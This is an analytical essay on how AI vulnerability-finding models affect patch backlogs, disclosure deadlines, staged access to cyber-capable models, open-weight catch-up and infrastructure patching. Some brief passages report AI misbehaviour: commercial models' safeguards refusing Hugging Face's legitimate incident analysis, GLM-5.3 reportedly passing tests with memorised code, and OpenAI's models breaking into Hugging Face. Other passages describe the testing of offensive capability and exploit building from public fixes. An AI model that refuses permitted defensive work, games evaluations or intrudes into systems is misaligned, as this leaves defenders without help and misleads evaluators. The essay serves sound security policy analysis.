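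The result depends on which rates AI doubles. In the example, AI doubles the rate at which attackers attract others but doesn't change the rate at which each one finishes an attack and moves on. The growth rate is the first rate minus the second, so it more than triples. If AI doubled both, the paper's formula would give an average of about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Cosandal and colleagues also consider a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, where the average stays finite as long as the repair queue is stable. The example is good evidence that equal progress by attackers and defenders does not guarantee the same level of safety, but it cannot show which side AI favours.

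Both papers also give some support to the long-run defence view. In each model, the long-run rate of repair work depends on how fast people create flaws. Faster discovery uncovers old flaws sooner, which can overwhelm a team for a while, but the surge becomes permanent only if programmers add new flaws faster than teams can repair them. Neither model can show how long a surge would last in real software, because that depends on how many old flaws remain.

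### A team with 60 findings a month

The size of a backlog can mislead. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and normally receives 15 findings, so it keeps up. When it starts using AI discovery, findings rise to 60 a month and the backlog grows by 40 a month. After six months, 240 findings are waiting, and a new one will wait a year if the team takes them in order.

Suppose only 5% of the findings are dangerous, meaning that an attacker would use them, and three of these arrive each month. A team that could recognise them would fix them within days and spend the rest of its time on the others. After six months it would still have 240 findings waiting, but none would be dangerous. A team that fixed findings strictly in the order they arrived would have about 12 dangerous ones in its backlog.

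Supporters of the surplus view would expect the first outcome, because a long list of unfixed flaws does little harm if attackers ignore most of them. The late-patcher view becomes more plausible if teams cannot tell which flaws matter, or if AI lets attackers use many more of them. If the share of findings that matter rose from 5% to 40%, 24 dangerous findings would arrive each month, and a team that can fix only 20 would fall behind however well it sorted them.

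Imperfect sorting leaves some risk, because an attacker may need only one dangerous flaw. If the team spots four out of five dangerous findings and the rest go into the ordinary queue, two or three dangerous findings will still be waiting after six months, which is far fewer than 12.

The evidence on exploitation suggests that only a small share of flaws matters. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 0.6% of new CVEs within a month of publication. Those flaws are hard to identify in advance. Lists of known exploited flaws identify them reliably, but only after an attack. For 23.4% of newly exploited flaws in that half-year, attacks began on or before the day of publication, so a team that waited for such a list would have acted too late to prevent the first attacks.

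Severity ratings are available earlier. By May, Mythos Preview had rated about 27% of Anthropic's candidates high or critical, which would be about 16 of the team's 60 monthly findings. The team could fix all of these with some time left. But some serious flaws are rated too low. By November, outside firms had reviewed 438 reported findings that Claude had rated medium or low, and judged 38 (9%) to be high or critical. That share is probably lower among all findings with those ratings, because Anthropic prioritises reporting the serious ones. Attackers also don't always want the most severe flaws, since some are difficult to use and some moderate ones are easy.

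Sorting patches also takes skill. A bank can check which of its systems use the affected code and whether outsiders can reach them. A dental practice with no security staff receives the same list of patches but may have no way to rank them. For users like this, installing every patch automatically is usually more realistic than sorting them better. The surplus view may therefore be correct for organisations that know their own systems well, but less so for others that face the same flaws and attackers.

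### The argument over deadlines

Coordinated disclosure gives maintainers a deadline because some would otherwise leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

| Stage | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
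| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publication of full details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

The separate seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same. Anthropic will make exceptions and agree a timetable with the supplier when software is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure, or when fixing a flaw requires a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines also do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the announcement did not state which deadline applies to them.

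Anthropic's main argument against the old 90-day period is rediscovery, where several people or models find the same flaw independently. The period made sense when a reported flaw was likely to stay secret for months. Anthropic no longer believes that it will, and reports that rediscovery is increasing as models improve. If an attacker has already found the flaw, keeping it secret doesn't stop the attacker and prevents users from protecting themselves.

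As models improve, they are more likely to find the same flaws. The best score on CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Two models that each find 85% of the flaws in a program must have at least 70% of all its flaws in common, whereas two that each find 20% might have none in common. Real programs are larger and more varied than a test, so the overlap in practice is probably smaller.

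Different groups have also found the same flaws outside the laboratory. Calif and OpenAI both reported one PHP flaw, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL that the security company Aisle had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's scan, somebody else would probably have found and reported the same problems, because many people now have capable AI models and tools. These cases show that attackers could find the same flaws, but not how often they do, because the finders were defenders who reported what they found.

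How much a shorter deadline helps depends on that unknown rate. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw on any day, the chance is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days, so two extra months of secrecy are dangerous. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the figures are about 9% and 3%. The extra two months then add little risk, and publishing a flaw that still has no patch would probably do more harm.

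A shorter deadline reduces the danger only if it leads to an earlier patch. Anthropic's average of two weeks is within 30 days, but some patches take much longer. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks to fix one flaw, which would have met the old 90-day limit. Under a strict 30-day limit, the flaw would have become public about six weeks before the patch. Anthropic might have granted an extension, since it accepts that some flaws cannot be fixed quickly.

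The change cuts by two thirds the time maintainers have to check a report of a serious flaw, write a patch and release it. Many are volunteers with limited time, and they may have to put off other work or release a fix with less testing. Anthropic accepts that the pressure on maintainers may grow. It promises to include guidance with every report and a suggested patch where possible, and to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

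Agreeing a slower pace of reporting also leaves flaws unreported for longer. Anthropic's deadline starts only when it sends a report, and in November it had thousands of confirmed findings that it had not yet sent. Shorter deadlines do not speed up fixes for those flaws, which other models can rediscover just as easily as reported ones. If deadlines lead maintainers to ask for fewer reports at a time, more flaws will wait in Anthropic's queue, where no public deadline applies.

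Some old reports of serious flaws will soon test the policy. Their 90-day limit has passed without publication, and Anthropic is giving the maintainers a final 30 days before it makes the reports public. Zorz observes that these flaws have already gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long. Some maintainers may have needed a firm date. Others may have no time or may no longer look after the project, in which case their users will learn of the flaw without getting a fix.

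Under the new rules, users who install patches late also have less time before the full details are published, even when the maintainer meets the deadline. An organisation that takes 40 days to install a patch used to finish before Anthropic published the details, but from January it will finish ten days after. Skilled attackers can already work out much of the detail from the patch, so the lost time matters less than it seems, but publication gives less skilled attackers the same knowledge.

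## What defenders gain by scanning their own code

A company that scans its own code decides when to search and has its own staff check the results. It can also fix the flaws it finds without waiting for an outside maintainer to respond, so it does not need a disclosure deadline. Several such companies report fixing flaws much faster than the maintainers of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

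| Result | Who counted | How the fix reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | Mozilla | Automatic browser update |
| Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious | Cloudflare, in figures that Anthropic published | Cloudflare changes its own systems; the number fixed is not public |
| Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Security in three weeks | Anthropic | Depends on each customer's software |
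| Anthropic fixed over 18,000 internal security issues | Anthropic, according to EconoTimes | Users have nothing to install |

### What the four counts cover

Mozilla has published the most detail. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Even then, an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox confines each website to a restricted part of the program. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test which flaws are usable, because it would rather spend the time fixing more flaws.

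Anthropic points out that 271 flaws is over ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. That earlier scan led to 22 fixes, 14 of them for high-severity flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). After Anthropic sent the first findings, Mozilla built its own search system on top of its existing testing tools. Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and its improved methods.

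Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, used an AI model to search for vulnerabilities in the systems its service depends on. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than how quickly the patch arrives, though Cloudflare sells that kind of protection.

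Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's code and can propose fixes. As of May, its users had patched about 700 flaws a week with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, while maintainers had patched a total of 97 flaws found by Anthropic's scan of open-source code. Anthropic did not publish how many companies took part, so the average number of fixes per company is unknown. It also did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many remained unfixed.

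The figure of 18,000 internal issues is the hardest to interpret because EconoTimes doesn't say what period it covers or define "security issue", which could mean anything from a serious flaw to a badly chosen setting. The number is evidence that Anthropic did a lot of security work, but it can't be compared with Mozilla's 271.

### Why owners usually fix faster

Anthropic says Claude Security's users were fast because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. Firefox is open-source too, so publishing the code does not in itself slow repair. The important difference is that Mozilla pays people to work on it. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and others checked reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026,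 including the 271.

This took people away from other work. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

The volunteer project radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, had nobody to reassign. It has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer, known as pancake, who looks after it as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes asking for a scan through Anthropic's OSS Scanner and receiving 372 reports by email two weeks later. The reports were clear and reproducible, and pancake spotted no false positives. The project's policy is to fix and disclose any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Mozilla's 271 flaws amounted to fewer than three for each person who contributed code, while pancake had 372 reports to deal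 with. Better reports take less time to check, but somebody still has to write and test the fixes.

A large paid staff does not guarantee quick repair either. *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May. A manager said that Mythos Preview had lived up to its reputation and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding and fixing flaws. In April the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and it found even more in the first half of May. Microsoft's record 622 fixes in July suggest that it was catching up, though this took months.

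Google also had a queue of flaws to fix. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) mentions one to two days for checking, fixing, testing and releasing a repair to its Chrome browser. Yet Google's August 2026 release notes for Chrome 152 list several critical flaws that Google itself had reported in late May. The shorter time is probably what Google can achieve for an urgent flaw, not a typical one. Even so, Google and Microsoft could assign paid staff to their queues and decide what to fix first. Attackers also had less chance to learn of the flaws because the same company found and fixed them.

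### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla argued in April that Firefox's flaws are finite. If so, repeated scans should find fewer and fewer. Two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, although it was pleased with the trend. In November, after Mozilla had spent months searching the browser with some of the best models available, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 previously undisclosed flaws (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

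Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), well below the total for Firefox 150. (The headline credits OpenAI's tools with all 167, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figure of 81.) But the two totals may not be comparable, because Mozilla has released new versions more often since September and each one may contain fewer weeks of repairs (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

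Mozilla's CVE totals are also a poor guide to how safe Firefox is. When Mozilla's own staff found several flaws of one common type, it used to group them under a single CVE, but it now gives each flaw its own. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 flaws. Under the new practice, the same flaws could add more than 300 entries to the public catalogue, though Firefox would be no less safe.

Chrome's fix counts also seem to fall, but the August count depends partly on how quickly Google was clearing its queue of reported flaws and is weak evidence of how many new ones it was finding. Google fixed 1,072 flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek counted 370 fixes in a late July release, and Chrome 152 had 327 in August. Google had reported many of those 327 flaws internally between March and May, and an outside researcher had reported one in September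 2021.

Results from Black Hat, a large annual security conference, show a different problem with counting. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how a team of undergraduates searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Their benchmark was a press report that Mythos had found 479 flaws there. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* gives their results:

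| What the team used | Flaws found in the Linux kernel |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPT models | About 300 |
| GPT models with a more structured search process | About 600 |
| The same, with training on the properties of known flaws | About 1,000 |

The team improved its methods and more than tripled its findings without access to Mythos. The first total therefore mainly measured what the tools could find, and the third may too. The students eventually found flaws faster than they could write them up with proposed fixes. Similarly, radare2's maintainer had fixed every flaw found through early access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and Mythos then found many more.

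A fair test of whether flaws run out would rerun the same model with the same effort on the same code, after developers had fixed everything the first run found. None of these repeat scans did that. They show that strong models leave plenty for the next model or method to find, but not how much is left. It is reasonable to predict that flaws will run out in code that stops changing, but no published count has confirmed this yet.

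### New code brings new flaws

Writing in WeLiveSecurity, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET nevertheless expects vulnerability discovery to peak, for much the same reasons as Talos, though he concedes that this may be misplaced optimism.

The forecast relies on developers checking new code before release, which is difficult. Google says that scanning the whole of Chrome cannot keep up with how fast its developers change it, so the company also uses AI to check each change before adding it to the browser. A clean scan applies only to the version scanned, because even code that nobody touches can become unsafe if a small change elsewhere removes something it relied on.

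Regular scanning can make a program much safer without ever removing all its flaws. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program starts with 1,000 flaws, its developers add 20 a month, and each monthly scan finds half of those present, which the developers then fix. The first scan finds 510. After six months only about 35 flaws remain, and the number eventually settles at 20, when each scan finds as many flaws as the developers have just added. If AI lets the developers write three times as much code with the same error rate, the number settles at 60. Checking changes before release would lower it again. Real programs will do worse if the scans always miss some kinds of flaws.

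The error rate of AI-written code therefore matters. The Hacker News, drawing on work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, reports that AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of code-generation tasks. Veracode sells tools for checking code, so it gains if customers worry about this. The figure also measures test tasks rather than finished products, and companies that review and scan the code will catch some of the mistakes. A small software supplier that uses AI to write code but not to check it could add flaws faster than before.

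Developers can also remove whole groups of flaws. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of Firefox after outside researchers found several ways to break out of the browser's restricted area by the same general method. In the logs of their AI scans, Mozilla's engineers saw many attempts at that method, and the new design had blocked them all. Google is moving parts of Chrome to programming languages that prevent the most common memory errors. Such changes last longer than individual patches, but they take years, and most of Chrome is still written in C++, an older language.

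### How good AI-written patches are

If people are the bottleneck in repair, the obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches. The best-known early test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, automated systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. Those systems are more than a year old, so today's models would probably do better.

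A contest can test whether a patch stops a known flaw and whether the program still passes a set of checks. But users also depend on behaviour that the checks don't cover, so an AI-written fix that passes could still break other people's software. The same problem delayed PHP's repair in 2024.

The large developers use AI to draft fixes. AI writes most of the candidate fixes for Chrome, and Google's developers review them. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws it reported, and Claude Security proposes fixes to its users. The Hacker News cites 1Password and Veracode as showing that AI-generated patches can introduce new security risks, which is a good reason to review them. The 44% figure covers code generation in general and does not measure how often patches fail.

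People write bad patches too, as the incomplete PHP2Shell fix showed. It would be useful to compare how often AI-written and human-written patches for similar flaws fail after review. The companies' published totals are not enough for this comparison because they include only the number of patches made, not how many later failed.

Patching quickly also carries a risk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the huge number of AI-found flaws could cause more system failures and outages if companies handled them badly. A browser maker can test a fix thoroughly before release and quickly replace a bad one, but a hospital that receives a bad patch may lose a system it needs that day.

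### Who benefits without doing anything

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, wrote that defenders gain an advantage only if patches reach users quickly. Browsers come closest to meeting that condition. A dental practice that uses Firefox received the fixes for all 271 flaws even if nobody there had heard of Mythos. Cloud customers also receive repairs to the provider's own systems this way, without even having to restart anything.

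Browser users can remain exposed after a fix is released. Chrome downloads updates automatically but normally applies them only when the user restarts the browser, and Google says this delay can add significantly to the risk from published flaws. Google has begun to restart Chrome automatically on Apple computers when no windows are open, and is working on updates that seldom need a full restart. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) explains that Mozilla keeps the details of fixed flaws private until most users have the update. This protects people who update late less well than it protects the majority.

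Attackers may not need those details. Firefox's code is public, so they can see a fix there before the update reaches any users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and such fixes to compromise six recent Firefox releases. One attack needed only about $1,000 of computing. The experiments did not target real users, but they show that even someone who installs every update immediately can be exposed until it arrives. Mozilla's faster releases should shorten that period.

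Organisations that control their own updates benefit from a vendor's scanning later than those that update automatically. Google offers businesses a version of Chrome that updates less often, for sensitive environments where staff must vet each change. A company that runs SharePoint on its own servers has to install Microsoft's fixes itself, however quickly Microsoft finds the flaws.

Makers of other products may also have to release fixes. Chrome draws on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. Many also appear in other companies' products, from Android devices to cloud systems. When Google repairs a shared component, Chrome users get the fix with their next update. Owners of other products that contain the component depend on the manufacturer for the fix, as they did with Heartbleed and wolfSSL.

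## Who can use the most capable models

Mozilla and Microsoft could search their code with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic had given them access. Most other organisations could not buy access. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users before offering it to everyone, if it ever does. How much a water company or a dental practice benefits depends on what those users fixed before attackers had a comparable model.

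### Why defenders get a head start

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If defenders get it first, they can find flaws, write patches and get users to install them while attackers still have weaker tools. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for this reason.

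The head start ends when somebody releases a comparable model without controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why open-weight models matter most here. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, ban some of them and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

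### From 50 partners to three tiers

Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) that about 50 organisations had access in early April. In early June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which had been poorly represented in the first group. Many were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

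This is a sensible way to allocate limited places. One fix from a supplier of that size can protect more people than thousands of small firms could by scanning their own systems, and a dental practice has little code of its own to scan. But small organisations often have small suppliers. A company whose booking software runs in 300 dental practices, or one whose pump controller is used in only a few dozen villages, would fall far short of that scale. Customers of these suppliers benefit only if a Glasswing partner fixes a component inside the product and the supplier passes the fix on.

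The US government then restricted access to newer models. According to Aspen Digital, the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, over a reported weakness in their safeguards, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Axios reported that before lifting them, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a limited group of government-approved organisations.

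On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to models with fewer safeguards, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Organisations and security teams apply for one of three tiers. The Hacker News reports how Opus 5.5's safeguards responded to 50 simulated attack tasks in two of the tiers.

| Access | Intended work | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
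| No membership | General use | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised test attacks | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Testing safety systems, for a few verified organisations | – |

The model completed 34 of the 50 tasks with Red Team Access, the same number as with no safeguards. The result suggests Defense Access gives an impostor little help with an attack. It does not show how often that tier blocks legitimate defensive work.

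The access tiers depend on the kind of work, so a two-person security consultancy could in principle apply. A small firm without security staff has nobody to do this work, so it would need a supplier or consultant with access.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organisations to register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In June it made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive and more capable, and the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

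Google's interval was much shorter. The company gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the purpose was to help defenders, 13 days is very little time to find flaws, write patches and get users to install them.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it too used a staged release. For two weeks only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu then published the weights.

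The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, they reported Anthropic's conclusion that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to hold back its own model. Testers also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

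Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers distrust open-weight models. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, which doesn't have that interest, also found a large advance. In an evaluation published on 30 October, it found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, as Pogorelec reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,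 researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Such tests may therefore overstate how well it would find flaws in code outside its training data, such as a manufacturer's private software. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects individual scores more than comparisons between models.

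Epoch AI combines results from many cybersecurity tests into one index. Its estimate of 16 October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses these scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | Closed | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April, to partners | Closed | 165 |
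| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | By October | Closed | 171 |

By this measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, so a five-point difference may not mean much. Anthropic's claim is also only about building exploits, while the index averages several abilities. Both assessments can be correct if GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that worried Anthropic but did not equal Mythos Preview in every respect.

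### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI gets a lag of six to seven months by counting back from October to the spring, when closed models had similar scores. The lag between the models' release dates is roughly four to six months, because GLM-5.3 had already been out for several weeks by October.

AISI measures the lag behind closed models by comparing release dates. In July it tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and got about as far on the 32-step attack as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found it level with a closed model from February. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's larger figure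 is therefore not evidence that the lag has started to grow again.

The lag may now be shorter for AI in general. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures do not measure cybersecurity, but if the cyber lag also fell to three months, suppliers would have only about one month to find and fix flaws in time for customers who take 60 days to install a patch.

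### What defenders could finish in 143 days

The first Glasswing partners had a head start of about 143 days, from the Mythos announcement on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. Those that joined in early June had about twelve weeks. The three tiers came more than five weeks after the weights were released, so anyone who first gained access through them had no head start over users of GLM-5.3, although the programme did offer stronger models.

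Installing patches takes up much of that time. An organisation that needs 60 days to install a patch had to receive it by 29 June to be protected by 28 August. A supplier of water-treatment equipment that joined Glasswing on 5 June would have had 24 days to find flaws in its equipment, fix them and release the patches. The power and water sectors joined late and tend to patch slowly, so their operators probably gained less from the head start than most.

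Firefox users did much better, because Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in April and the browser updates itself. Open-source projects without paid staff were far behind on fixes. When GLM-5.3's weights were released, at least 74% of the reports that Anthropic had sent to open-source projects by May had no known patch, though some reports were duplicates or mistakes.

### Whether the restriction helped

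The dates suggest that restricting access to the models gave useful time mainly to large software companies and to those of their customers who receive automatic updates.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay was necessary. Early in the autumn he argued that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in April would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but no sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was that more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public sign of new harm.

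That evidence is weaker than it looks. By September defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and similar models, and a successful head start would also have resulted in little visible harm. In April, attackers with the same capability could have targeted a version of Firefox with 271 more flaws. A month is also a short time to judge by, since attackers often start using a flaw much later than that. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written on 30 October after critical flaws in PHP and the code-hosting software GitLab, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it.

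Some security experts think defenders never needed the restricted models. Axios reports that of 18 flaws disclosed together in curl, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview one. Aisle uses both commercial and open models with a harness, software that connects a model to tools and memory and organises its work. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with two generally available Claude models to replicate findings by models like Mythos.

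Curl is only one project, and the comparison does not account for how much effort each side made. Repeating a known discovery is also easier than making it. But the results are consistent with those of the undergraduates who searched the Linux kernel without Mythos. Skilled defenders and attackers could probably have found many flaws in April with models already on sale.

The restriction may still have hindered attackers more than the defenders it left out. Mythos Preview's largest advance was in building exploits, which attackers need and defenders such as Mozilla can often do without. I think this is the best argument for restricting the model, and it applies even if cheaper models are good at finding flaws.

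Axios reports that high costs and changing access rules make it almost impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the best US models consistently. Cost is the easier obstacle to remove. AISI estimated that one long test attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched or trailed. A small firm could afford either, but cheaper models aren't enough, because it would also need someone who can run a harness and judge the results.

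Aspen Digital complains that US policy has put restricting models ahead of helping critical infrastructure operators. It cites the export restrictions, the limited release of GPT-5.6, and two bills in Congress that would let the government restrict or shut down dangerous models. It argues that such measures lose their effect as open-weight models catch up. The dates partly support this. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the export restrictions began, and GLM-5.3's weights followed about ten weeks later. But GLM-5.2 only matched a model from February, so the restrictions did keep some capability from attackers for a while. The policy was also not purely restrictive, since the executive order of 2 June directed CISA to help infrastructure operators obtain security tools.

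Restrictions can also hinder defence, as they did in July. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. *when guardrails go wrong* treats this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. It is a strong example, at least for organisations with Hugging Face's expertise. Anthropic's Defense Access tier covers this kind of work, but it opened nearly twelve weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

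Other critics think the effort to keep these models from attackers is bound to fail. Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare in late June, called it "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about criminals who run a capable model privately and use it at many stages of an attack. The model does not need to be the best available for this.

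Uren is probably right about where things are heading, but even a temporary delay can be worthwhile, depending on how many patches users install in the meantime. The programmer jyn makes a similar point in *a year to fix security*. It warns that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme are running out of time now that Zhipu has also released a cheaper version, GLM-5.3 Flash. jyn thinks AI can find and fix the flaws fast enough and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

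The closed models have since moved ahead again. If the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models will match the October scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by about May 2027. A hospital that takes 60 days to install patches would need to receive the resulting fixes by about mid-March to install them in time.

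## How exposed critical infrastructure is

A 60-day patching cycle would be fast for much of the operational technology that runs power grids and water systems. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that flaws in operational technology can stay unpatched for years after they become known. If AI discovery does the most harm to those who patch late, the owners of this equipment should be among the worst affected. But an attacker who wants to stop a pump needs more than a flaw in its software, and that may protect some plants even if they never catch up on patches.

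### Why industrial equipment gets patches late

Restarting a controller to patch it may stop the machine it runs. Engineers also have to check that the new software still closes a valve or trips a breaker when it should, so they delay many patches until a planned shutdown.

A hypothetical water treatment works can install patches only during its annual maintenance shutdown, and its engineers need two months to test each patch first. If patches are released at random times, the average wait from release to installation is eight months and the longest is fourteen. If AI helped the supplier release each patch two months sooner, one patch in six would be ready for an earlier shutdown and installed a year sooner. The other five would be installed on the same date as before.

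Many operators also don't know what software they have. Industrial devices contain embedded software that the owner rarely sees, and much of it comes from companies other than the device's manufacturer. One common component is the TCP/IP stack, which lets a device communicate over a network. In 2020 and 2021 the security company Forescout examined a series of these stacks and found flaws in all but one. Some were almost 30 years old. Their developers were still releasing patches, but SecurityWeek reported that many never reached the devices in use. One reason was "silent patching", in which a developer fixes a flaw without requesting a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. The device's manufacturer then has no reason to issue an update, and the owner has no reason to ask for one.

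In 2026, Forescout still described industrial and medical devices as "often unmanaged, unpatched, and poorly understood". It advises owners to find out which devices they have before doing anything else. Forescout sells security products for such devices, but the advice is sound because an operator can't patch or isolate a device it doesn't know it has.

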